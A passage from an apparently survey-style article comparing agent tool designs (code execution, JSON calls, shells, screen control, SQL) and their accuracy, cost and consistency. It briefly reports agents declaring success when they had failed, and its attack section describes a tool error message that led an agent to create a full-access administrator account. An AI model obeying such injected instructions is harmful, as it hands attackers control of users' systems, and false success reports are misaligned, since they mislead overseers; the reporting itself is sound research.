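These tasks suit code by design. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them using code, and many need counting or sorting that no single tool does. Some of the gain may therefore come from reliable arithmetic rather than a better way to call tools. Zheng and colleagues conclude that code helps with computation more than with judgment. It added 10.6 points on tasks labelled as filtering records by several conditions and 7.6 points on tasks labelled as depending on an exact limit, such as a room's capacity. That difference is small, and the average task has more than two such labels.

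Code also made success more consistent, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result with code, succeeding in all three attempts on 68.7 percent of tasks, up from 50.8 percent without it. But for nine of the 11 models, the results with code on this measure apparently leave out some tasks that the results without code include. Their percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if the total is 284, not 323. The average success rates don't have this problem.

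Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, found a smaller and less consistent effect on 309 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. Code did at least as well as JSON calls for 11 of 14 models, but averaged 77.0 percent across all 14, compared with 78.6 percent for JSON calls. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 20 to 27 points lower with code because they wrote the characters `\n` instead of actual line breaks, which stopped longer programs from running. The other 11 models averaged 82.3 percent with code and 78.0 percent with JSON calls.

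Each tool in this test simply returned the arguments it had received, so the test could not measure how well a program uses real results. In one task, the agent has to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. The model's program called the circle tool, ignored its output, calculated the circumference itself and passed that to the second tool. This is a fair test of writing correct calls inside a program, but it leaves out passing data from one tool to another, where code should help most.

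Patel and colleagues also found a limit on how many calls some models can write at once. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call when a request needed up to 70 calls. When a request needed 72, it made them all only 75 percent of the time, and when a request needed 100, it never did. When it called the tools from code, it made every call at both 72 and 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 calls with or without code. This limit would not matter for a job on 50 tickets, but it might for one on 500.

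Patel and colleagues also tested a longer tool list, adding definitions from unrelated subjects until the model had 128 tools, with 31 requests per condition. The average score with JSON calls fell only from 83.6 to 81.3 percent. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so this is more direct support for the earlier inference that unrelated tools do strong models little harm. With code, the score rose from 72.6 to 78.1 percent, which they present as a sign of robustness, but it remained below the JSON score.

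### How much does code save?

In Anthropic's worked example, a manager asks which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. Ordinary calls put more than 2,000 expense items into the model's context, whereas a program that makes the calls itself returns only the two or three people who overspent. Anthropic measured a smaller reduction on complex research tasks, where average token use fell 37 percent, from 43,588 to 27,297.

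*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* compares ordinary tool calls with calls made from code on MCP-Bench, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers. It covers ten servers, 34 tasks and three models from the GPT-4 family. Agents making ordinary calls often took dozens of turns, while those using code finished most tasks with a single program. The code agents also used fewer tokens and less time on average, and saved most on tasks involving two or three servers. But they had more unusually slow runs, mainly because they sometimes had to look for tools across many servers. They loaded only the tool definitions they considered relevant, so part of the saving came from showing them fewer tools.

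Three judges based on GPT-4o rated the quality of the work about the same in most settings. Some tasks with three servers went worse with code because the program missed a condition. An agent making ordinary calls could notice the problem partway through and adjust. Ordinary calls also suited tasks such as summarizing a Reddit discussion, where each result affects what the agent should read next.

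Savings in money depend on the agent as well. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, replaced all the tools of two coding agents with one that runs Python and shell code. This is a general tool rather than a program restricted to typed tools, but it tests the same claim that running code is cheaper than calling tools. They compared its cost with that of the cheapest alternative set of tools:

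| Agent | Computation tasks | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | −24.6% | +14.4% (not significant) |
| OpenAI's Codex CLI | −6.7% (not significant) | −19.9% |

Task completion rates differed by less than three percentage points. The savings are far below the 98 to 99 percent token reductions that Yang and colleagues cite from company reports on agents connected to large external services.

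### Code combined with tool search

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested code and tool selection both separately and together. The experiment used a simulated workplace with 12 servers and 42 tools, 119 tasks and three open models with their reasoning switched off. With plain MCP, the model saw every definition and every result. In code mode, it saw one tool for searching and one for running programs. Two further versions used a router, a small model that picks a few tools before the agent starts. These are the success rates and average tokens per task:

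| Agent | Plain MCP | Router, ordinary calls | Code mode | Router, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7%, 26,602 | 82.4%, 15,099 | 99.2%, 4,362 | 98.3%, 5,703 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6%, 16,779 | 86.6%, 10,439 | 89.1%, 5,112 | 93.3%, 3,921 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1%, 74,608 | 56.3%, 35,547 | 55.5%, 7,553 | 67.2%, 9,867 |

Rai chose the main comparisons and their measure before running the final test. The measure, called utility, subtracts a charge for tokens and time from the success rate:

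U = success − 0.01 × (tokens / 1,000) − 0.002 × seconds

Code mode raised utility over plain MCP by 0.36 for Qwen and 0.86 for Nemotron. Gemma's gain of 0.12 could be due to chance. Utility depends heavily on the price assigned to tokens, which accounts for 0.67 of Nemotron's 0.86 gain, but task completion also rose by 13 percentage points for Qwen and 19 for Nemotron.

Moving from plain MCP to code mode hides the tool definitions as well as introducing code. Comparing the two versions with a router isolates the effect of code better, because the agent starts with a short list in both. In that comparison, code raised success by 16 points for Qwen, 7 for Gemma and 11 for Nemotron. However, the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, and when Rai allowed for this, the gain in utility was statistically significant only for Qwen.

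Rai expected a router in front of code mode to beat code mode alone, but the final test did not confirm this, even after Rai doubled the number of tasks to 238. The router seemed to help the two weaker agents and slightly hurt Qwen, which already completed nearly every task.

Rai also enlarged the catalogue with real tool definitions that the tasks didn't need. Qwen did this test twice, once during development and once on the final tasks:

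| Tools | Plain MCP, development | Code mode, development | Plain MCP, final | Code mode, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | Overflow | 0.90 | Overflow | 0.90 |

Each run had ten tasks and one seed (a single random version of the simulated workplace), so a difference of 0.10 is one task. The results can't show whether 200 tools lowered accuracy. The difference in token use is much clearer. In the final run with 200 tools, plain MCP used 148,000 tokens per task and code mode used 7,800. With 2,000 tools, the definitions no longer fit in the model's context window under plain MCP, while code mode used 12,000 tokens per task.

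Searching for tools, rather than calling them from code, prevented the overflow, but the scale test had no agent that searched for tools and then called them in the ordinary way.

### Results the model has not seen

With ordinary calls, the model reads a tool's result before deciding what to do with it, but a program has to handle results that the model hasn't seen yet. The ticket program reads a field called `owner_email` from each ticket. If the field is really called `owner` or `contact`, the program fails, and the model can't learn the right name from a definition that describes only the tool's arguments.

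In Rai's main test, the functions came with handwritten notes on what each tool returns. Removing these notes changed the results dramatically:

| Agent | Plain MCP | Code mode without notes | Code mode with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% |

Without the notes, two of the three agents would have been better off with ordinary calls. If an experiment finds code mode worse, poor documentation may therefore be the reason. Rai wrote the notes and refined them on practice tasks, so the descriptions that come with real MCP servers might help less. Anthropic advises developers to document return formats so that the model can write code to handle them. The model can also check the format by printing one record before it writes the main program, but this takes an extra turn.

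A wrong assumption doesn't always cause an error. Suppose `search_tickets` returns 25 tickets at a time, along with a marker for the next page. A program that ignores the marker would print "Closed 25 of 25 tickets" and leave the other 25 open. With ordinary calls, the marker would at least be in the model's context.

### New openings for attack

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* lists 16 kinds of attack on agents that call tools from code and demonstrates four of them. In one, a database tool returns an error message that tells the agent to create an administrator account with full access. The agent writes a new program that creates the account and then answers the user's question. The study reports that this attack and another that used a false tool result worked only against the agent that called its tools from code.

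Ordinary tool calls are probably vulnerable too, since an agent that makes them also reads error messages and can call the same account-creation tool. In a small pilot by Rai, instructions hidden in tool results succeeded in 14.8 percent of runs with plain MCP and 9.3 percent with code mode, but the difference could be due to chance. The code itself is a clearer danger, because it can read files or contact other machines unless the sandbox prevents it.

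### What code does not fix

Code did little to help Mak and colleagues' typed-tool agents, partly because a program can call only the functions it has, and these agents had no tool for running other software.

Failures inside a program reach the model late. Suppose the ticket program closes the 31st ticket and then can't send the email, because the owner's address no longer exists. The program stops before its `print` line, so the model gets an error message but no count of the tickets already closed. If it runs the same program again, the search returns only the 19 tickets that are still open, so the owner of the 31st never hears that it was closed. With one call per turn, the model would have received the email error straight away.

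Some safeguards catch errors earlier or limit the damage. *NetAgent* (2026), a system for analysing network traffic, checks each piece of code against the tools' definitions before running it. It then runs each step in a fresh sandbox and keeps only the results the step explicitly records, so a failed step leaves no half-finished files behind. But discarding a sandbox doesn't undo actions outside it, such as closing a ticket or sending an email. Anthropic recommends programmatic calling particularly for operations that are safe to repeat, such as looking up a record.

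Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest in *HyperTool* that a program can keep results it only has to filter or pass on, but should return results to the model if they have an unfamiliar format, call for judgment or might change the plan. In the ticket task, printing the 50 ticket numbers and dates before running the loop would add 1,000 tokens to the context (20 per ticket), a tenth of what the full records would add.

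## When do specialised tools do better?

Specialised tools have raised accuracy in several experiments, although Mak and colleagues' agents gained nothing measurable from typed tools once they had a shell. In most of the experiments where specialised tools helped, the agent's general tool suited the work badly. With it, the agent had to click through menus, count records spread over thousands of files, or edit code with commands that the models of 2024 handled poorly.

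### Tools added to screen control

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and responds with mouse clicks and keystrokes. Screen control is a general tool that works with almost any program, but a simple job can take many steps. In an example from *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), installing an extension in a code editor takes at least four steps on the screen but only one call with a suitable tool.

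The researchers gave agents 361 desktop tasks, first with screen control alone and then with 158 MCP tools as well. The scaffold showed only the tools for the program in use. In 250 of the tasks, at least one tool could save the agent effort. These are the results with up to 50 steps per task:

| Model | Screen only | Screen and tools | Change, 250 tasks with a useful tool | Change, other 111 tasks |
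|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | +18.0 | +4.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | +18.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | +5.1 | +5.8 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | +4.9 | +3.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | +4.2 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | −0.6 | +3.9 |

Gemini and o3 were poor at screen control and gained 18 points on tasks where the tools applied, but little on other tasks, so the tools almost certainly caused the improvement. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-VL, which gained just as much on tasks where no tool saved effort. Jia and colleagues suggest that irrelevant tools may help a model rule out wrong approaches, but chance could also explain a gain of that size.

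The catalogue also suited these tasks unusually well. The researchers had o3 write programs to solve the benchmark's tasks, turned 72 working programs into candidate tools, and then removed tools that fitted only one task. Because some of the tools began as model-written code, an agent with a shell might not have needed them.

Jia and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how many useful tool calls each one offered. On tasks with four useful calls, Claude 4 Sonnet never succeeded with the screen alone and succeeded 16.7 percent of the time with tools. Its accuracy dropped sharply as the number of useful calls rose, and they conclude that tools are harder to combine than clicks. But tasks with more useful calls were also harder with the screen alone, so the drop may have little to do with tools. The drop is also not evidence about long tool lists, because the tasks were grouped by the number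 of useful calls, not by the number of tools listed.

A separate test varied which tools Gemini saw. With a limit of 15 steps, it completed 20.5 percent of tasks when it saw only the relevant tools, 15.5 percent when it saw all 158, and 7.4 percent when it had none.

### Later tests with the same benchmark

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *ToolCUA*. Adding the tools lowered the scores of all five existing models they tested. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost the most, falling 13.5 points from 61.9 to 48.4 percent, and the smallest drop was 0.8 points.

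Claude 4 Sonnet scored almost the same with tools in both studies, at 43.3 and 43.5 percent, but with the screen alone it scored 40.1 percent in the first and 47.7 percent in the second. The studies' results for this model therefore differ mainly in how well it used the screen. Jia and colleagues ran every model in a configuration designed for another agent, GUI-Owl, and acknowledge that this may have affected some results. The comparison is rough because Hu and colleagues left out the benchmark's impossible tasks, but it suggests that tools add less when an agent already handles the screen well.

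Training can help a model decide when to switch from clicking to using tools. Hu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do this, and it scored 46.8 percent with tools and 42.9 percent without them.

In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of one small model, one that reasons before acting and one that doesn't, in the same scaffold with five runs of 309 tasks. Tools raised the reasoning version's success rate from 30.5 to 34.5 percent but lowered the other version's from 25.4 to 19.5 percent. The version without reasoning sometimes invented tool names, and more often declared success when it had failed.

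Some of the reasoning version's gain can't have come from using tools. Its success rate in the media player VLC rose from 24.7 to 40.0 percent, even though it never called a tool there. VLC accounted for 13 of the roughly 62 extra successes across the five runs. The researchers attribute such changes to the altered prompt and ordinary variation between runs.

The model also called a tool in only 24 percent of the tasks where one applied. When the researchers rewarded tool calls during further training, its use of spreadsheet tools rose from 3 to 33 percent, but its accuracy on new tasks did not improve.

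### An agent that stopped at the answer

Adding a second general tool can also lower an agent's score. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the desktop of a fictional office manager, with 17 web applications that hold his bank records, email and travel bookings. It has 184 tasks, and a language model grades each run against a list of criteria. With screen control alone, GPT-5.5 earned 50.5 percent of the available credit. In a preliminary run that added a shell, it scored about 24 points lower.

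GPT-5.5 tended to find an answer in the shell and report it without carrying out the rest of the request. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the user asks who receives his bank transfers each month and wants the recipients ranked in a spreadsheet. An agent with a shell can work out the ranking from the bank's data and put it in its reply without creating the spreadsheet.

The researchers then added a short instruction to use the shell for reading and computing, and the screen for doing what the user asked. With it, GPT-5.5 scored 54.1 percent, which was 3.6 points more than without the shell and nearly 28 points more than with the shell but no instruction. These were single runs, so the smaller gain could be luck, but the larger one is too large for that. The tools were the same before and after, so the agent's trouble was in choosing between them and judging when the task was finished.

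Part of the 24-point loss may come from the grading. The grader looks at screenshots, so an agent could lose credit for work it did correctly through the shell. For example, one Claude model read three projects through the application's API and lost credit because it never opened them on the screen. Some users wouldn't mind that, though a failure such as a missing spreadsheet would matter to anyone.

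Even with the instruction, the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, fell from 20.2 to 7.0 percent when given a shell, because it kept mixing the two tools' formats in a single call.

### Shell against SQL

Vercel's data agent kept its SQL tool when it moved to a shell, and the test that Vercel and Braintrust later ran supports that choice. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, agents answered questions about a collection of GitHub issues and proposed code changes, such as how many open issues mention "security". One agent queried a database, another used a shell to search the same data as files, and a third had only simple tools for searching and reading files:

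| Agent | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | 156,000 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Shell | 52.7% | 1,062,000 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| File tools | 63.0% | 1,276,000 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

These first results exaggerate the shell's weakness. The shell was a software imitation called just-bash, and some of its commands timed out after ten seconds because they checked 68,000 files one at a time. The agent also had no description of how the files were organised, and five of the test's expected answers needed correcting. After repairs to the shell and the test, the gap "narrowed significantly", but the post gives no new score for the shell.

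SQL probably keeps an advantage over even a perfect shell on questions like these. A database can count matching records in one query, while an agent with a shell has to write a small program that opens every file and handles its format. The SQL tool is a general tool too, but it is specialised for one kind of data.

The most reliable agent had both a shell and a database. It answered with SQL, then checked the answer by searching the files. It consistently scored 100 percent, while the agent with only SQL occasionally made mistakes. Because of the checking, it used roughly twice as many tokens as the SQL-only agent.

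### From SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent

In 2024, purpose-built commands beat a plain shell at fixing bugs. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, kept the shell and added commands for finding, viewing and editing code. They tested the agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18.0 percent of 300 bugs with the new commands and 11.0 percent with only a shell. (The paper's headline gap of 10.7 points is less fair, because it uses a shell agent that had no worked example in its prompt, whereas SWE-agent had one.)

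The commands did nothing that a shell can't do, so coverage doesn't explain the gain. The researchers changed one part of SWE-agent at a time to find out what did:

| Version | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without a syntax check | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer that shows the whole file instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |

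The edit command mattered most. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo had to rewrite a whole file to change a few lines, or use `sed`, a search-and-replace program that is awkward for multi-line changes. Neither method showed the model what it had changed. SWE-agent's command displayed the new lines and rejected any edit that broke the code's syntax. After one failed edit, an agent's chance of eventually making a successful one fell from 90.5 to 57.2 percent.

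A year later, mini-SWE-agent dropped all these commands and kept only bash. According to *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, it runs each command independently of the last and doesn't keep a shell session open. The SWE-bench team now uses it to compare language models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs that human reviewers have checked. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 percent with mini-SWE-agent, and the company has stopped testing new models because scores can hardly rise further. Yang and colleagues used a different selection of 300 bugs, but that could explain only a small part of the difference between 11 and 97 percent.

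The models account for most of it. With the same scaffold and the same single tool, scores in Vals AI's table run from 7.8 percent for Cohere's Command A to Opus 5's 97.0. Training matters here as well as general ability. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared bash alone with bash and seven tools for files, searching and web pages:

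| Model | Bugs fixed, all tools | Bugs fixed, bash only | Cost per bug, all tools | Cost per bug, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | $0.09 | $0.03 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | $0.34 | $0.35 |
| Nemotron 3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | $2.33 | $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | $3.14 | $1.72 |

The smallest Nemotron kept calling tools it had learned to use in training but no longer had. On a second benchmark, made up of command-line tasks, 66 percent of its bash-only runs ended after calls to these missing tools. The largest Nemotron packed more into each command and did slightly better without the extra tools, at half the cost.

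The scaffold matters too. In this scaffold, Mistral fixed 45.4 percent of the bugs with only bash. Vals AI tested it on the same 500 bugs in mini-SWE-agent, also with only bash, and measured 66.4 percent, which is close to its score with all the tools. A developer who had tried only the first scaffold might have concluded that Mistral needs specialised tools to fix bugs.

Scaffolds with more tools can still be cheaper. In Vals AI's table, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 88.6 percent of the bugs at $1.92 each in mini-SWE-agent, and 85.8 percent at $0.67 each in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 fixed 82.6 percent at $1.36 each in mini-SWE-agent, and 76.4 percent at $0.65 each in Codex. These products differ in their prompts and context management as well as their tools, so the saving may have other causes. Mak and colleagues also note that Live-SWE-agent once led the SWE-bench Verified rankings with specialised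 tools that the agent made for itself.

### When to add a specialised tool

A specialised tool can help by supplying knowledge that the model lacks, such as the pitfalls that the ServiceNow researchers' agent had to learn from its own mistakes. How much it helps depends on the model. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) added four purpose-built commands to agents that operate Android phones through a shell. GPT-5.3 Codex, the weakest of the four models, improved by 11.8 points in one scaffold and 14.3 in another, partly because the commands handled the quotation marks that it often got wrong in bash. No other combination of model and scaffold changed by more than 1.4 points. A tool like this may be useless a year later, as SWE-agent's edit command probably is for today's best models, so developers should retest it whenever they change models.

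Specialised tools also do better when they give an agent access to something it can't otherwise reach. K and colleagues' agents, for example, could analyse their data only through typed tools. Screen control can be better for the same reason. In the experiment by Fan, Li and colleagues, no tool applied to 79 of the 309 tasks, including recolouring a slide, so the agent needed the screen. Even a stronger model still needs a tool that provides otherwise unavailable access, unless the environment changes.

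A tool can also make a common operation cheaper. Suppose its definition is d tokens long, a task takes T turns, and cached tokens cost a fraction c of the normal price. If the agent uses the tool k times per task on average, and each use saves the price of s input tokens, the tool pays for itself when

k × s > d × (1 + c(T − 1))

With a 400-token definition, 30 turns and cached tokens at a tenth of the price, the right-hand side is 1,560. If each use avoids a failed command and a retry that together cost as much as 2,000 tokens, the agent has to use the tool about four times in every five tasks to break even. Developers can easily overestimate k, because models often fail to use tools that would help, as Fan, Li and colleagues' agent did.

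The formula leaves out safety, which can justify a tool that the agent rarely uses. In the helpdesk example, `close_stale_tickets` might save no tokens, but preventing one mass closure of the wrong tickets could matter far more than the tokens its definition uses.

A tool can seem to meet one of these conditions and still make an agent perform worse, so it's worth running the same tasks with and without it. Yang and colleagues built a search tool that showed one match at a time, modelled on the editors that programmers use. With this tool, GPT-4 Turbo often went through every match until it ran out of money or context, and it fixed fewer bugs than with no search commands.

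## Are agents with fewer tools more predictable?

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it will succeed again at a task it has already done. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times. One solves each task 80 percent of the time, while the other always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the other two. Both average 80 percent, but the second agent's owner can learn which two tasks not to give it, while the first agent's owner has to check its work on every task.

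### Measuring consistency

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, a measure that distinguishes these agents. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. For the first agent, pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. For the second, it is 0.80, because five attempts at a task either all succeed or all fail. An older measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. It favours the first agent, which scores more than 0.99 with five attempts, while the second scores 0.80.

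To estimate pass^k, a researcher runs each task n times and counts the successes, c:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. A task with eight successes in ten runs gets 56/252, or 0.22, for k = 5. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the fifth power gives an estimate that is too high on average, in this case 0.33.

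In the original tests, GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of customer-service tasks for an online shop on the first try and about 25 percent on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded on all eight tries for only about 2 percent of tasks, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on many others.

An agent's average score can stay steady even when its results on individual tasks vary a lot between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five repeat runs of a coding agent on GLM-5.1, a mid-range model. The overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.94, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 of 87 tasks succeeded at least once in five runs, but only 12 succeeded every time.

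pass^k also depends on the average. If an agent's success rate on every task drops from 95 to 90 percent, pass^5 drops from 0.77 to 0.59, so a small loss of ability can look like a large loss of consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure that separates the two better. A task with success rate p scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The two agents in the example score 0.36 and 1.

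By this measure, a tool set with gaps can make an agent very consistent. The typed-tool agents in the ServiceNow study failed all 90 tasks that involved ordering an item, because they had no tool for it. Their owner could have predicted every one of these failures, but wouldn't want an agent that is predictable for this reason.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from 2024 to 2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks. Outcome consistency was low for all of them and had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Where they could, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Results still varied because small differences in how servers schedule and round calculations can change a model's output. The study used one scaffold for each benchmark, so it doesn't compare tool sets.

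### Outcome, path and side effects

A developer might want to predict the outcome, path and side effects of the helpdesk task. The outcome is whether the agent closes the 40 old tickets and emails their owners. The path is which calls it makes, in what order, and what they cost. The side effects are anything else it changes, such as a second email to the same customer or a file of addresses left on the disk.

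Most tests measure only the outcome. Yao and colleagues compare the whole database with the expected result at the end of a run. This detects unwanted changes to the records and lets the agent reach the result by any sequence of actions, but an agent can still pass after processing a return that the customer never confirmed. Alier Forment and colleagues checked four things in their GitHub experiment, such as whether the new branch existed. An agent that also edited an unrelated file would have passed.

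Typed tools make the possible calls easy to list. An agent with `search_tickets`, `close_ticket` and `send_email` can make three kinds of call, although their arguments can vary endlessly. A shell offers many ways to get the same result. For example, an agent can create a GitHub branch with `git`, GitHub's command-line program, `curl` or a Python script. Even when the list of possible calls is short, an agent may choose different ones from run to run.

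*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured consistency in agents with ten typed tools for jobs such as searching email and booking meetings. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each did 19 tasks ten times. The tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tool names and 0.69 for the arguments. Depending on the model, ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences.

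Success was more closely related to variation in the sequence of tools than to variation in the arguments. When a model used similar sequences across runs of the same task, 90.2 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 percent when the sequences varied more. The similarity of arguments had no significant relationship with success, and many of the differences were harmless, such as a search worded differently. Task difficulty may partly explain the link between sequences and success, because a hard task can make an agent both less consistent and less successful.

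Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, avoided that problem by comparing each model's successful runs with its own failed runs at the same task. The runs came from Toolathlon, a benchmark with 604 typed tools, on which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Of the 801 model-task pairs with at least one success, only 286 had three. Successful runs stayed slightly closer than failed runs to the set of tools that most successful runs of that task used. After a call outside that set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

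Lee concludes that drifting from the usual path causes failure. However, successful and failed runs showed no detectable difference in drift during the first half of a run. Drift could also be a symptom of failure, since an agent that is already in trouble may start trying unusual tools. Lee estimates that if the third of runs that had drifted furthest were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points. Restarting would be risky if the agent had already sent half of its emails, because it might send them again.

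The wording of the request also affects consistency. In Yagubyan's tests, vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" lowered argument similarity from 0.72 to 0.52 and sequence similarity from 0.89 to 0.79. Rabanser and colleagues found that rephrasing the instructions made many models less accurate, whereas changing naming conventions and data formats in the tools had little effect on most. Clearer instructions may improve predictability more than a shorter tool list, although neither study varied the number of tools.

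### More consistent with five tools than with one

The most careful comparison of tool sets gives little support to the idea that fewer tools make an agent more consistent. In their bug-fixing study, Xu and colleagues compared six tool sets, including bash alone and bash with simple file tools, that gave agents nearly the same abilities. Each model's average success was similar with all six, but pass^9 was not:

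| Tool set | Tools | Qwen3Coder-30B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 1 | 0.020 | 0.266 | 0.252 |
| Python | 1 | 0.002 | 0.249 | 0.252 |
| Bash and a scratchpad for notes | 2 | 0.017 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| Bash and a tracker for hypotheses | 2 | 0.031 | 0.265 | 0.271 |
| Bash and plain-language search | 2 | 0.032 | 0.235 | 0.295 |
| Bash and tools to search, view, edit and create files | 5 | 0.094 | 0.280 | 0.283 |

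Only the largest set of tools did better than bash for all three models. The number of tools doesn't explain these results, since the three sets with two tools had different effects and Qwen did worse with Python than with bash.

Xu and colleagues emphasize that consistency improved by up to 4.7 times. That was Qwen's gain, from 0.020 with bash alone to 0.094 with five tools, which implies that it fixed one of the 65 bugs in all ten attempts with bash and six with five tools. The gain was similar with 30 attempts. Kimi's and Sonnet's gains were equivalent to only one or two bugs. Kimi's gain also persisted with 30 attempts, but more attempts at the same 65 bugs can't show whether it would carry over to other bugs. Qwen and Kimi also showed gains in smaller tests on other coding tasks.

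The extra tools probably helped Qwen by preventing slips. With bash, it averaged 1.64 code-breaking edits and 0.96 malformed commands per run. With the five tools, these fell to 0.19 and 0.01. Calls aimed at the wrong target, such as a file that doesn't exist, rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the tools reported mistakes that bash had let through. Kimi and Sonnet made few such errors with bash, so they had less to gain. The researchers did not test whether fewer errors caused the better consistency, but the explanation is plausible, because a random slip can make one attempt fail while the next succeeds.

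The plain-language search tool made the agents' steps less predictable. It passes the agent's request to a second copy of the model, which searches the code with bash. In repeated attempts at the same bug, all three models read more varied sets of files with the tool, partly because the wording of their early searches varied more, but their final changes to the code were about as similar to one another as without it. The extra variation may not matter to a developer who only needs the bug fixed, but it might matter to an auditor who has to compare runs step by step.

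### How much the cost varies

Alier Forment and colleagues came close to testing the effect of a longer list on cost, because they ran the same GitHub task with and without a server that offers 44 tools. Attaching the server multiplied the median number of input tokens by very different factors in the five scaffolds that support MCP:

| Scaffold | Tokens with MCP, relative to the command line |
|---|---|
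| Claude Code | 0.57 |
| qwen-code | 0.74 |
| Hermes | 0.84 |
| opencode | 0.95 |
| Codex | 16.09 |

Codex's figure comes from two completed runs with the server and four without it. In one of the runs with the server, a small model made 108 tool calls and used 2.4 million tokens.

The researchers then ran every configuration that used a locally hosted model three times, without changing anything. In the 21 configurations with more than one completed run, the run that used the most tokens typically used 1.51 times as many as the run that used the fewest, and in the worst case 5.41 times as many. They concluded that this variation was too large for their data to reveal an effect of the interface in either direction. A developer who tries each interface once and sees less than about a twofold difference in token use can therefore conclude very little about the interfaces.

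In the repeated runs, agents completed the task 25 times out of 29 with each interface. One combination, qwen-code running GLM-5.2 with the MCP server, failed all four attempts across the original and repeated runs. This is a reason to repeat failed runs as well as successful ones, because a single failure could come from bad luck or from a setup that never works.

### Changing the order of the list

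If a model favours tools near the top of a list, reordering the list can change the model's behaviour. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the first of two identical tools more often than the second. Blankenstein and colleagues also found that preferences between equivalent APIs depended partly on position.

Order seems to matter less when the tools do different jobs. Wu and colleagues gave small open models a list of 15 tools in five different orders and found no consistent preference for tools at the beginning or the end. Which tool a model was about to call explained more than four times as much of the variation in its hidden states as the tool's position in the list did.

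Jia and colleagues shuffled their usually alphabetical list of 158 desktop tools and report a "substantial effect" on performance. Most of the difference came from tasks where no tool could help, and results barely changed on the rest, so the effect is hard to attribute to the choice of tools. They suggest that the agent may get hints from the order about other ways to solve a task, but ordinary variation between runs could also produce such a difference.

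A fixed list has the same order every time, so a model that prefers tools near the top will be biased but fairly consistent. Tool search could turn that bias into inconsistency, because the model writes its own query on each run, and a different query can return different tools in a different order. The varied searches in the study by Xu and colleagues suggest this is likely, though those searches were for code, not tools.

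### The missing experiment

No published study appears to isolate the number of tools as a cause of inconsistency. Xu and colleagues repeated their runs, but their tool sets differ in kind as well as number, and the largest has only five tools. Mak and colleagues added 60 typed tools to a shell but reported average scores, not results from repeated attempts. Shi and colleagues compared paths between two formats with the same actions, but not between repeated runs in one format.

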